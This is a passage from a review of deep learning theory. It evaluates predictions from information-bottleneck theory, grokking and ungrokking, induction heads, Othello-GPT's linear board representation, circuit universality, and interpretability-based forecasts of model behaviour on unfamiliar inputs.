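Z is the layer's activity with a little noise added, σ² is the variance of the noise, and V measures how widely the patterns for inputs of the same class are scattered. As the patterns within each class move closer together, V shrinks, and so does the limit on surplus information. They also showed that this can happen long after the network has fitted its training data, and that the delay depends on the strength of weight decay. The noise is still a choice made for the analysis, but it appears explicitly in the theorem, so its effect on the limit is clear.

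Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, instead changed the quantity that is supposed to fall. Their version is based on *synergy*, the information that several inputs give only in combination. The standard measure showed compression for only one of five activation functions, tanh, while the new one showed it for all five. They give independent reasons for using synergy, including an argument that it improves generalisation. But they knew which networks had failed to compress when they designed the new measure, so its success on those networks only accommodates results that were already known. They also still estimate information by binning.

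Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to large language models in *Learning is Forgetting*. They report that a model with 7 billion parameters first gained information about its input and then slowly compressed it, while smaller models struggled to compress. They also report that, across six families of models, those closer to the theoretical ideal did better on standard tests. This is the best recent support for the expectation that the phases would appear in larger networks. However, the estimator is a softened form of binning that uses only the direction of each activity pattern and ignores its size. The measured fall in information may therefore reflect clustering of directions, and the correlation with test scores does not show that compression caused the better scores.

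*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes mixed evidence on whether compression occurs, including a report of both phases in a large image classifier. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) says the inconsistent findings undermine information bottleneck theory as a causal explanation of generalisation, although it still inspires research.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) ran the most careful recent test of that causal claim in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, using networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such units has 1,024 possible patterns, few enough to estimate the information reliably from 10,000 test images. They argue that Lorenzen's layers had far too many possible states for reliable estimates, but this objection is weaker for the original task, where the 4,096 patterns include every possible input.

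Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four data sets. Compression was common, with the information usually ending at least 25 per cent below its peak. They then compared the information left in a layer with the network's accuracy across various strengths of weight decay. In 12 of 19 comparisons, networks were more accurate when the layer kept more information. The opposite was true in 4, and the other 3 showed no clear relation. Two of the 12 involved layers too wide for reliable estimates, but excluding them does not change the overall result. They suggest that the results vary because a layer can compress its input by discarding either irrelevant details or information that the network needs.

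## Grokking and the prediction that it can reverse

A network can keep improving long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. In the most extreme cases, its test accuracy stays low for thousands of passes through the data and then rises to almost 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this behaviour in 2021 and called it *grokking*. One theory of grokking also predicted the opposite change, ungrokking, before anyone had reported it.

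### Addition on a circle

Most experiments on grokking use modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. A network trained on some of them could memorise their answers, or it could learn a rule that also works for the rest.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the questions, about 3,800, with strong weight decay. The model soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent.

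They then worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. To add the two angles, it uses a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, just as adding 113 does in this arithmetic. The network then gives every possible answer c a score based on

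cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One value of k would leave some wrong answers with almost the same score. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is only one short of 113. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score 1.4.

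Nanda and colleagues checked this description by removing parts of the network's output. The loss rose significantly when they removed any of the five frequencies, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything else. Other networks may add differently, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the hyperparameters produced different circuits.

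Knowing the five frequencies let the researchers measure how much the network had relied on them earlier in training. The network memorised the training answers in the first 1,400 epochs. The trigonometric circuit then grew until about epoch 9,400, with little effect on the test loss. The sudden improvement in test performance came at the end of this gradual change, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

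This detailed explanation came after the event, since the frequencies were taken from the trained network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no way to predict when the jump would happen. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) later tried to predict the timing by comparing how fast networks memorise with how fast they generalise. In its tests with different strengths of weight decay, this comparison added nothing to estimates based on the modulus and the weight decay alone.

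### Two circuits that compete for weight

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that two kinds of circuit compete inside the network. One memorises the training answers and the other computes them by a general rule. Both get the training questions right, so training accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the network uses.

Weight decay can. A network's score for each possible answer is called a *logit*. Once its answers are right, it can still lower its loss by raising the logits of the correct answers, which makes it more confident, but this usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training in effect minimises

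prediction loss + ½α‖θ‖²

where α is the strength of the weight decay and ‖θ‖ is the *weight norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. Strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one lowers the total, so training gradually does this.

Grokking follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, because the network memorises first and later shifts to the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two fixed tables of answers whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. Test loss fell after a delay when the generalising table was both more efficient and slower to learn. It never fell when that table was less efficient, and it fell immediately when both were equally quick to learn. The simulation shows that these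 conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs more weight as the training data grow. A general rule already covers the new examples and needs no more weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising incurs 1 unit of penalty per example and the general rule incurs 1,000 units however many examples there are. Memorising has the smaller penalty with 400 examples, but the general rule does with 3,800. The penalties are equal at 1,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the *critical dataset size*.

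### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this theory and tested them on small transformers, mainly with addition modulo 113. The simplest was that memorising should require a larger weight norm as the training set grows, while generalising should not. They trained some networks on random answers, which follow no rule and so can only be memorised. They compared these with networks that had trained on large data sets and produced more than 95 per cent of their output by the trigonometric method. For the same logits, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm when there were more examples, and the generalising networks did not.

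This result supports a necessary step in the argument, but the prediction was not very risky, since most people would expect storing more random answers to take more weight. The test also measured whole networks. Nobody had identified the memorising circuit inside a network that contained both circuits, and Varma and colleagues could only estimate its contribution by subtracting the trigonometric part and taking what remained.

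The prediction of ungrokking was much riskier. If a network has grokked and then continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient option. Weight should move back to the memorising circuit, and test accuracy should fall. Networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*, but here the network would see nothing new. The theory also implied that the drop in test accuracy would set in sharply around a particular dataset size.

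The explanation also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final test accuracy. In the invented example, doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the crossing point stays at 1,000 examples. Someone who saw weight decay only as a guard against overfitting would probably have expected stronger weight decay to keep test accuracy higher.

To test both predictions, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 questions and then continued training them on smaller subsets. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, even though the networks had earlier trained on those questions too. The curves for different strengths of weight decay were nearly identical. Ungrokking also occurred in many of the nine other tasks they tried, and in most of them weight decay did not change the subset size at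 which it began.

The last prediction, *semi-grokking*, was that a network trained from scratch on a dataset near the critical size might end up with a mix of both circuits and only middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 of them clearly ended this way, including one with a test accuracy of 83 per cent.

Varma and colleagues count this among their four confirmed predictions, but they also say that the theory did not strictly imply semi-grokking. Gradient descent could instead have settled on one circuit or the other in every run. That result would have fit the theory equally well, so finding semi-grokking supports it only modestly. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the 6 would have done the same with more training.

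The theory gave no value for the critical size, and the experiments did not find a single one. A network trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, but networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical size is an oversimplification, because a network's starting point affects which circuits it finds. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) later found that the critical size also depends on the model, and that larger models need less data to generalise.

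Even with these qualifications, ungrokking is among the best examples of a deep learning theory predicting a new phenomenon. The same researchers made and tested the predictions, and readers have only their account that the predictions came first. But the predictions that there would be a sharp threshold and that weight decay would not matter were specific enough that the experiments could easily have contradicted them.

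### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection is that networks can grok without weight decay, as Power and colleagues had already observed. Varma and colleagues replied that their explanation is incomplete but not wrong. They suggested that something else, such as the implicit bias of gradient descent, also favours the generalising circuit, and that weight decay adds to its effect. This would explain why grokking usually takes longer when weight decay is weaker. However, they proposed this extra influence to fit known results and did not measure it.

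In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) suggested a rival explanation. The network at first behaves like the kernel models described earlier, fitting the training data without changing its features, and they proposed that it generalises only when it later learns better features. In one of their examples, a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent grokked without weight decay, and its weight norm rose during training.

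They could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant keeps training close to the kernel regime for longer. In a transformer like Nanda's, with its usual optimiser, a small enough constant eliminated the delay. This is good evidence that slow feature learning contributes to grokking. It might also explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn, which Varma and colleagues had left open. But slow feature learning doesn't obviously explain why a network that already has good features would lose them when its training set shrinks.

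A more mundane explanation is rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a tiny number to a much larger one can leave the larger one unchanged. If the correct answer's logit exceeds the others by enough, the computer rounds that answer's probability to exactly 1. The loss becomes zero and learning stops, sometimes before the network has begun to generalise. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual softmax function with one that avoids this problem. Networks learning addition modulo 113 then grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm rose substantially.

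Weight decay keeps logits from growing, so it may help networks grok partly by preventing rounding errors. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but this may be weaker evidence than it seemed for an explanation based on the size of the weights. Prieto and colleagues also removed the part of each update that only scales up the logits, and the networks then generalised without the usual delay.

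Other penalties can also replace weight decay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, and the network grokked while its ordinary weight norm increased. A defender of the efficiency theory could reasonably measure efficiency by whichever penalty the training uses, but that wouldn't work for the networks of Kumar or Prieto, which had no penalty.

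The most recent papers still disagree about the role of weight decay. According to *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay, though regularisation affects whether a network reaches a given test score. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives the weight-decay account more support. It compared nine ways of training a network on modular addition, and those that never generalised within 15,000 epochs were the ones that left a lot of weight in directions that don't affect the training answers. Weight decay would normally remove this weight. A survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola, described in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), found that support for the existing explanations varies with the task, architecture and training settings.

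Grokking can occur without weight decay, so the competition that Varma and colleagues described can't be its only cause. Their successful predictions all concerned networks trained with weight decay, so examples of grokking without it don't undermine those predictions.

Outside that setting, a network can lose the ability to generalise even when its training data stays the same. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a handwritten-digit classifier without weight decay for about ten million steps. It grokked, and then its test accuracy collapsed to about 50 per cent while its training accuracy remained perfect. They call this *anti-grokking* and note that Varma's theory does not predict it. Adding weight decay made the collapse smaller.

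### A pronoun rule that a language model learns and loses

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Juliana Li and Diya Sreedhar trained small language models (11.5 million parameters) and found a similar reversal. They tested the models on openings such as "Sue cried because". A model that matches pronouns to names should prefer "she" as the next word, even though "he" is more common in the training text overall.

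One model trained on web text followed the rule in 94 per cent of such tests by step 925. By step 3,500 it scored close to zero, although the text still contained evidence for the rule. It still chose "he" correctly after boys' names. Li and Sreedhar concluded that a general preference for "he" had displaced the rule, and that the model had not forgotten how to complete these sentences. The loss curve showed no sign of the change.

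The phenomenon takes its name from Varma's work, but its cause must be at least partly different, because the web models were trained without weight decay and their training data did not shrink. Li and Sreedhar proposed that a rule's survival depends on its *support frequency*, which is how often the rule wins in the training text.

Li and Sreedhar's first large test consisted of 18 runs, covering two collections of text, three data budgets and three random starts. The pronoun rule persisted in all 9 runs on TinyStories, where support for it is common, and in none of the 9 on web text, where support is rare. All four predictions registered for this test passed. But the two collections differ in many other ways, so they also edited the support directly.

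In TinyStories, they changed "she" to "he" after girls' names and left the rest of the text alone. Changing every case destroyed the rule in all three runs, as predicted. Changing 44 per cent, which left roughly equal evidence on each side, did not destroy it in any run. They also tested the rule that "an" comes before a vowel by changing 50, 67, 75, 90 and 100 per cent of the cases of "an" to "a". Average accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 67, 49, 29, 13 and 0. They had registered a prediction of this steady decline. They had also predicted that the rule would survive when they changed half the cases, but it did not.

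In the reverse experiment, Li and Sreedhar added sentences that supported the pronoun rule to the web text, at up to three times the frequency that sustains the rule in TinyStories, but the rule did not recover in any run that passed the controls. They suspected that too much of the support had come after the collapse, so they registered a new test that concentrated it earlier in training. The new test also failed. One model followed the rule perfectly while the extra sentences lasted but lost it afterwards.

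The added sentences used different names from the test sentences, so the models had to learn a general rule to pass. Most of these runs received the extra support from the start of training, so they test whether support can prevent the loss as much as whether it can reverse it. Frequent support was not enough to keep or restore the rule in the web text, which seriously limits how much support frequency can explain.

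The full record has 42 registered predictions, 8 of which could not be scored because a measurement failed its checks or an edit to the text damaged unrelated abilities.

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilot on data budgets | 0 | 1 | 0 | Loss of rules at the smallest budget |
| Survival across the 18 runs | 4 | 0 | 0 | |
| Public language models | 2 | 2 | 0 | Depth of the collapse in the smallest model; a count of borderline cases |
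| Critical-frequency theory | 0 | 2 | 0 | Both predicted rankings of rules by support |
| Internal mechanism | 3 | 1 | 2 | A claim about every run |
| Adding support | 3 | 3 | 2 | Recovery at two doses; a steadily larger effect at higher doses |
| Removing support for the pronoun rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | |
| Timing of added support | 1 | 1 | 2 | Recovery after early support |
| Removing support for "an" | 3 | 2 | 0 | Survival with half the cases changed; failure of a control test |
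| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 | |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | |

Of the 34 predictions that could be scored, 65 per cent passed. The misses varied greatly in importance. In the smaller public models from other developers, the rule also appeared and then collapsed, and the collapse was deeper the smaller the model, as predicted. The registered prediction of how deep the collapse would be in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, missed by only 0.008 but counted as a failure.

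The failed claim about every run is more informative. Li and Sreedhar had assumed that the pronoun rule would end below 50 per cent accuracy in all the web runs, but one ended at 77 per cent. The prediction about survival still passed, because 77 per cent was below the 80 per cent they required for survival. This failure and the failure to restore the rule were the two registered refutations mentioned earlier.

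The two failures of the critical-frequency theory matter most for the study's main idea. The theory was meant to make numerical predictions from support frequency, using the ratio of how often the text supports a rule to how often it supports the competing habit. It predicted that rules with a higher ratio would do better on web text. They did at the largest data budget, but the order tended to reverse at the two smaller ones. It also predicted that the gender rules, which the models lost, would have the lowest ratios, but two rules that the models kept had lower ones.

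Li and Sreedhar found that their counting method had missed many relevant cases in the web text. They then tried a simpler method, which gives ratios below 1 for the two gender rules and above 1 for the others. That result is an accommodation, because they already knew which rules had survived. They have since trained a separate set of 18 models and registered predictions for them but have not looked at the results, so the simpler method's predictions are still untested.

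## Circuits as predictors of behaviour

The efficiency theory of grokking depended on how much weight two circuits needed and very little on how they worked. A description of how a circuit works might predict the effects of altering the network, the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, or which circuits other networks contain. Researchers most often test predictions about alterations, although people who rely on a network usually care more about how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

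### Induction heads

One of the best-known circuits in language models copies patterns from earlier in the text. It consists of *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information mainly from those with large weights.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) uses the opening of a Harry Potter novel as an example. The first two times "Mrs" appears, "Dursley" follows. When "Mrs" appears again, an *induction head* finds what followed it before and makes "Dursley" more likely. This usually helps, but here the next word is "Potter", and models get worse at predicting "Potter" once they have induction heads.

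The circuit needs two heads in different layers, so a model with only one layer can't implement it. The first head adds information about the previous token to each token. The second can then search for tokens that came after "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly early in training in every model they studied with two or more layers. At the same time, these models suddenly got better at *in-context learning*, which means using earlier text to predict later text. Their in-context learning score, the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, while one-layer models improved very little.

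Induction heads might have caused the improvement, or both might have come from something broader, such as the model learning to combine its layers. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. A head finds matches by comparing the current token with a list of numbers for each earlier token, called its *key*. They mixed each key with the one before it:

new key_j = s × key_j + (1 − s) × key_(j−1)

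Each head has its own s, a number between 0 and 1 that is set during training. When s is close to 0, a search for "Mrs" leads directly to the token after it, so one layer is enough.

If induction heads caused the improvement, it should now appear in one-layer models, and perhaps earlier in deeper ones. Both happened. The one-layer result is good evidence because the change supplied only the information that was missing according to the theory. Learning to combine layers could not explain the result, since these models have only one. The evidence is weaker for larger models. The table gives Olsson and colleagues' own ratings of the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. "MLP layers" are the layers that process each token separately.

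| Evidence | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |

For large models, they therefore relied mainly on correlations and on the similarity between large and small models.

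Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later removed heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to test *few-shot learning*, in which a model sees a few worked examples of a task and then has to do it. Few-shot learning depended mainly on *function vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task. Some of these heads are also partly induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed few-shot learning about as little as removing heads at random.

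This doesn't contradict the earlier measurements, because Olsson and colleagues had measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In all but the smaller models, removing induction heads reduced that difference more than removing function vector heads, though the gap between the two effects narrowed as model size increased. But many readers had also taken induction heads to be the main mechanism of few-shot learning, and that extrapolation failed. In the smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally for few-shot learning, so a study of small models alone could easily have missed the problem.

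### The board inside Othello-GPT

Many interpretability methods assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks represent features as directions in their activations. If this is right, a *linear probe*, which computes weighted sums of the activations, should be able to read any feature the network uses.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) seemed to find an exception. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board and flip their opponent's discs. They never gave the model the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

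Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time in every layer, while a nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time in the best layer. When the researchers altered the activations so that the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. The model was evidently using a representation of the board, and that representation did not seem to be linear.

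Neel Nanda suspected that Othello-GPT represented some simpler feature linearly. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he recounts that the clue came from neurons whose activity alternated from move to move. The model represented discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Suppose a direction has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". A black disc is then +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Over a whole game these values cancel out, so a linear probe looking for "black" finds almost nothing.

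In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with 99.6 per cent accuracy. They could also flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a probe's direction to the activations. The model's predictions then had an average of 0.10 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, down from 2.72 without the intervention. The earlier, more complicated method averaged 0.12.

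There is some second-hand evidence that the prediction came first. Nanda had heard that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, pre-registered it in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the first study and expected a truly nonlinear representation. But the hypothesis did not specify which features would be linear, so a failed probe can't easily refute it. If "mine" and "yours" had failed, its supporters could have tried other features. The probes and interventions are strong evidence for this particular representation, but weaker evidence that all features are linear.

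Nanda and colleagues also predicted that, if the model works out legal moves from the board, the complete board should be readable in an earlier layer than the correct moves. This prediction failed. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often readable first, and this became more common towards the end. Altering the model's internal board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, so the model was still using it. The researchers suggested that simpler circuits also help late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves.

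### Features on curves

Later work contradicted the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. The modular addition circuit also uses circles. A weaker form of the hypothesis, in which a feature can occupy a few dimensions, is consistent with these results but rules out less.

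In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, the model has to determine whether the next word will fit. It represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads twist such curves to estimate the distance to the end of the line.

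A description of such a curve may hold only over the range that researchers measured. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a language model's representation of character counts with an idealised helix. The helix accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in the representation for counts of 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent for counts of 20 to 300.

### What other networks contain

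*Universality* is the hypothesis that different networks learn the same circuits. If it is true, an explanation of one network will save work on the next. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda tested the hypothesis on *groups*, sets whose elements combine in pairs according to certain rules. The numbers in modular addition form a group, and so do the 120 ways of reordering five cards, which are combined by doing one reordering after the other.

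They proposed a single algorithm for every finite group. The network represents the elements a and b as matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

trace(M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which gives the highest possible score. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, and the score becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)). Nanda's team had already found this formula, without the factor of 2, in their grokked network. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks consistently learned this algorithm, but the choice of matrices varied from run to run, so they called their evidence for universality mixed.

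In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on reorderings of five or six cards and described a different algorithm based on sets called *cosets*. For example, one coset contains every reordering that moves the first card to third place. If one reordering moves the first card to third place, and the next moves the third card to fifth, the combination moves the first card to fifth. Several such facts are enough to identify the answer. A circuit built from cosets also produces regular patterns in the matrix description, so some of the evidence for Chughtai's algorithm also fits this one.

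Later that year, Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to unify the two explanations. They used their own explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without checking every input. For reorderings of five objects, it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, and gave a weaker guarantee or none for the rest. The two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The test is demanding because an explanation that leaves out an important part of the computation can't support a strong guarantee.

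*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argued that apparently different circuits for modular addition are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. A more abstract description fits more networks but usually predicts less about each. This one still predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the experimental results matched.

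*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the board game Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. But two networks can contain the same representation and use it differently. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation of the board even in one-layer models, but changing it did not affect their moves the way it did in deeper models.

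Induction heads appear in many language models, and researchers have tried to predict when they form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula for the number of training updates:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of text sequences in a batch and C is the length of each in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the heads should form after about 2,800 updates. With 512 sequences, they should form after about 780, although the model will have read nearly nine times as much text by then. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

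The formula's predictions have a 0.986 correlation with the observed timing, but Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to these results, so this is not a forecast. The formula may also not extend to other tasks. In it, longer sequences make the heads form after fewer updates. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives the opposite for a minimal artificial task, where the time needed grows with the square of the sequence length. To explain a similar conflict with another study, Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer sequences make the right token harder to find, but in natural text they also contain more repeated phrases to learn from.

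### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

Gurnee and colleagues used their account of line breaking to construct a *visual illusion*, their term for a sequence of characters that disrupts the model's counting. Some of the heads that normally find the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in lists of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads shifted some of their attention to it, and the model became less likely to start a new line where it should. Ordinary tests of line breaking would probably never have included this input, so the explanation led the researchers to an error that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. However, this is a single kind of error in one model, and it does not show how many others the explanation would fail to predict.

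In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict more systematically when a model will be wrong. They used five tasks, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. In one, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had located intermediate results inside the model, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.

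Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies an intermediate result from the model's processing of a new question into its processing of questions it has already answered correctly. If the answers change as the explanation implies, the model probably computed that result properly, so the method predicts a correct answer to the new question.

Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the dollar sign in the questions was replaced with the lira sign, counterfactual simulation scored 0.86, while the model's confidence in its answers scored at most 0.63. Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of 10 tests with altered questions.

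The method's advantage depended on how well researchers understood the task. On unaltered questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.81 for confidence. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their very incomplete account of how the model answers such varied questions. They also chose alterations that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy, so the results don't show how well the method would work on altered questions in general.

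### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues ran the most thorough test of predictions about behaviour on new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to label sequences of brackets as true or false. The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a sequence is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one.

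| Sequence | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Yes |
|)) | False | False | Yes |
|)( | True | False | No |

The networks varied in depth (one, two or three layers), heads per layer (two or four) and weight decay (three strengths). The team trained 15 networks with each combination, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the kinds used in training, so ordinary testing could not show which rule a network had learned.

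The team then tested the networks on 1,000 sequences like the last one in the table. Sixty-six networks followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, labelled a sequence true whenever it began with an opening bracket. They could not have relied on this rule for the familiar sequences, because it mislabels half of the false ones.

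To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers examined its attention on familiar sequences. In "())(", the third bracket is a *violation*, because by that point there are more closing brackets than opening ones. Some attention heads consistently gave violations a different amount of attention than they gave other brackets. The researchers called these *hierarchical heads* and expected networks with them to follow the nesting rule.

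The prediction was usually right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the unfamiliar sequences. But the method missed about a third of the networks that followed the rule this often. The team also tested the method on networks set aside for testing and compared it with two others. One used general attention statistics, such as the largest weight, and ignored the brackets' structure. The other used only the number of layers and heads and the weight decay. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a network that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't.

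| Basis of prediction | Networks set aside at random | Networks with untried training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knew how similar networks had turned out could best predict the rule without looking inside the network. For untried combinations of depth and weight decay, those settings were almost useless for prediction, and looking inside helped. But the general statistics predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both tests, so the researchers' interpretation contributed less to the success than it first seems.

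They repeated the study with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. From "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a wrong rule, which moves the first one. Models with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to follow the correct rule in unfamiliar ones. Predictions based on this head scored 0.76, this time slightly better than the 0.72 from general statistics.

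### Heads that predict a rule without producing it

Next, Victoria Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads caused the bracket networks to follow the nesting rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which erased the patterns. Networks with heads that always favoured violations then followed the rule less often, as expected. Most hierarchical heads were of another type, which favoured violations only if the sequence ended with one. Networks with these heads followed the rule more often after the change, so the pattern had reduced the behaviour it predicted. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

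This result depends on how the researchers classified the heads. For this comparison, they used the heads' behaviour on the unfamiliar sequences. When they instead used behaviour on familiar sequences, as they had for the predictions, erasing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A quarter of the second type had switched to favouring violations on the unfamiliar sequences. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and still suppress it, but not that this was true of most of the heads behind the original predictions. In the English models, flattening the predictive heads' attention made almost no difference to which rule they followed.

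Victoria Li and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful for its predictions even if it does not describe the cause. They compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance without showing that one causes the other. This is reasonable when there are many similar networks to learn the correlation from, but the developer of a large language model may have only one or two. The correlation can also weaken when training changes, as the lower scores for untried settings show. It is also a poor guide to changing a network's behaviour, since strengthening a head that suppresses the nesting rule would probably make the network follow the rule less.

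Huang and colleagues found that many internal features predicted whether a model would answer familiar questions correctly, but few still did after the questions changed. Those few tended to be features that affected the model's answers, which is some evidence for basing predictions on causes. These results are compatible with those of Victoria Li's team, because Huang and colleagues tried to predict which of one model's answers would be right, while Li's team tried to predict which of many networks had learned a given rule.

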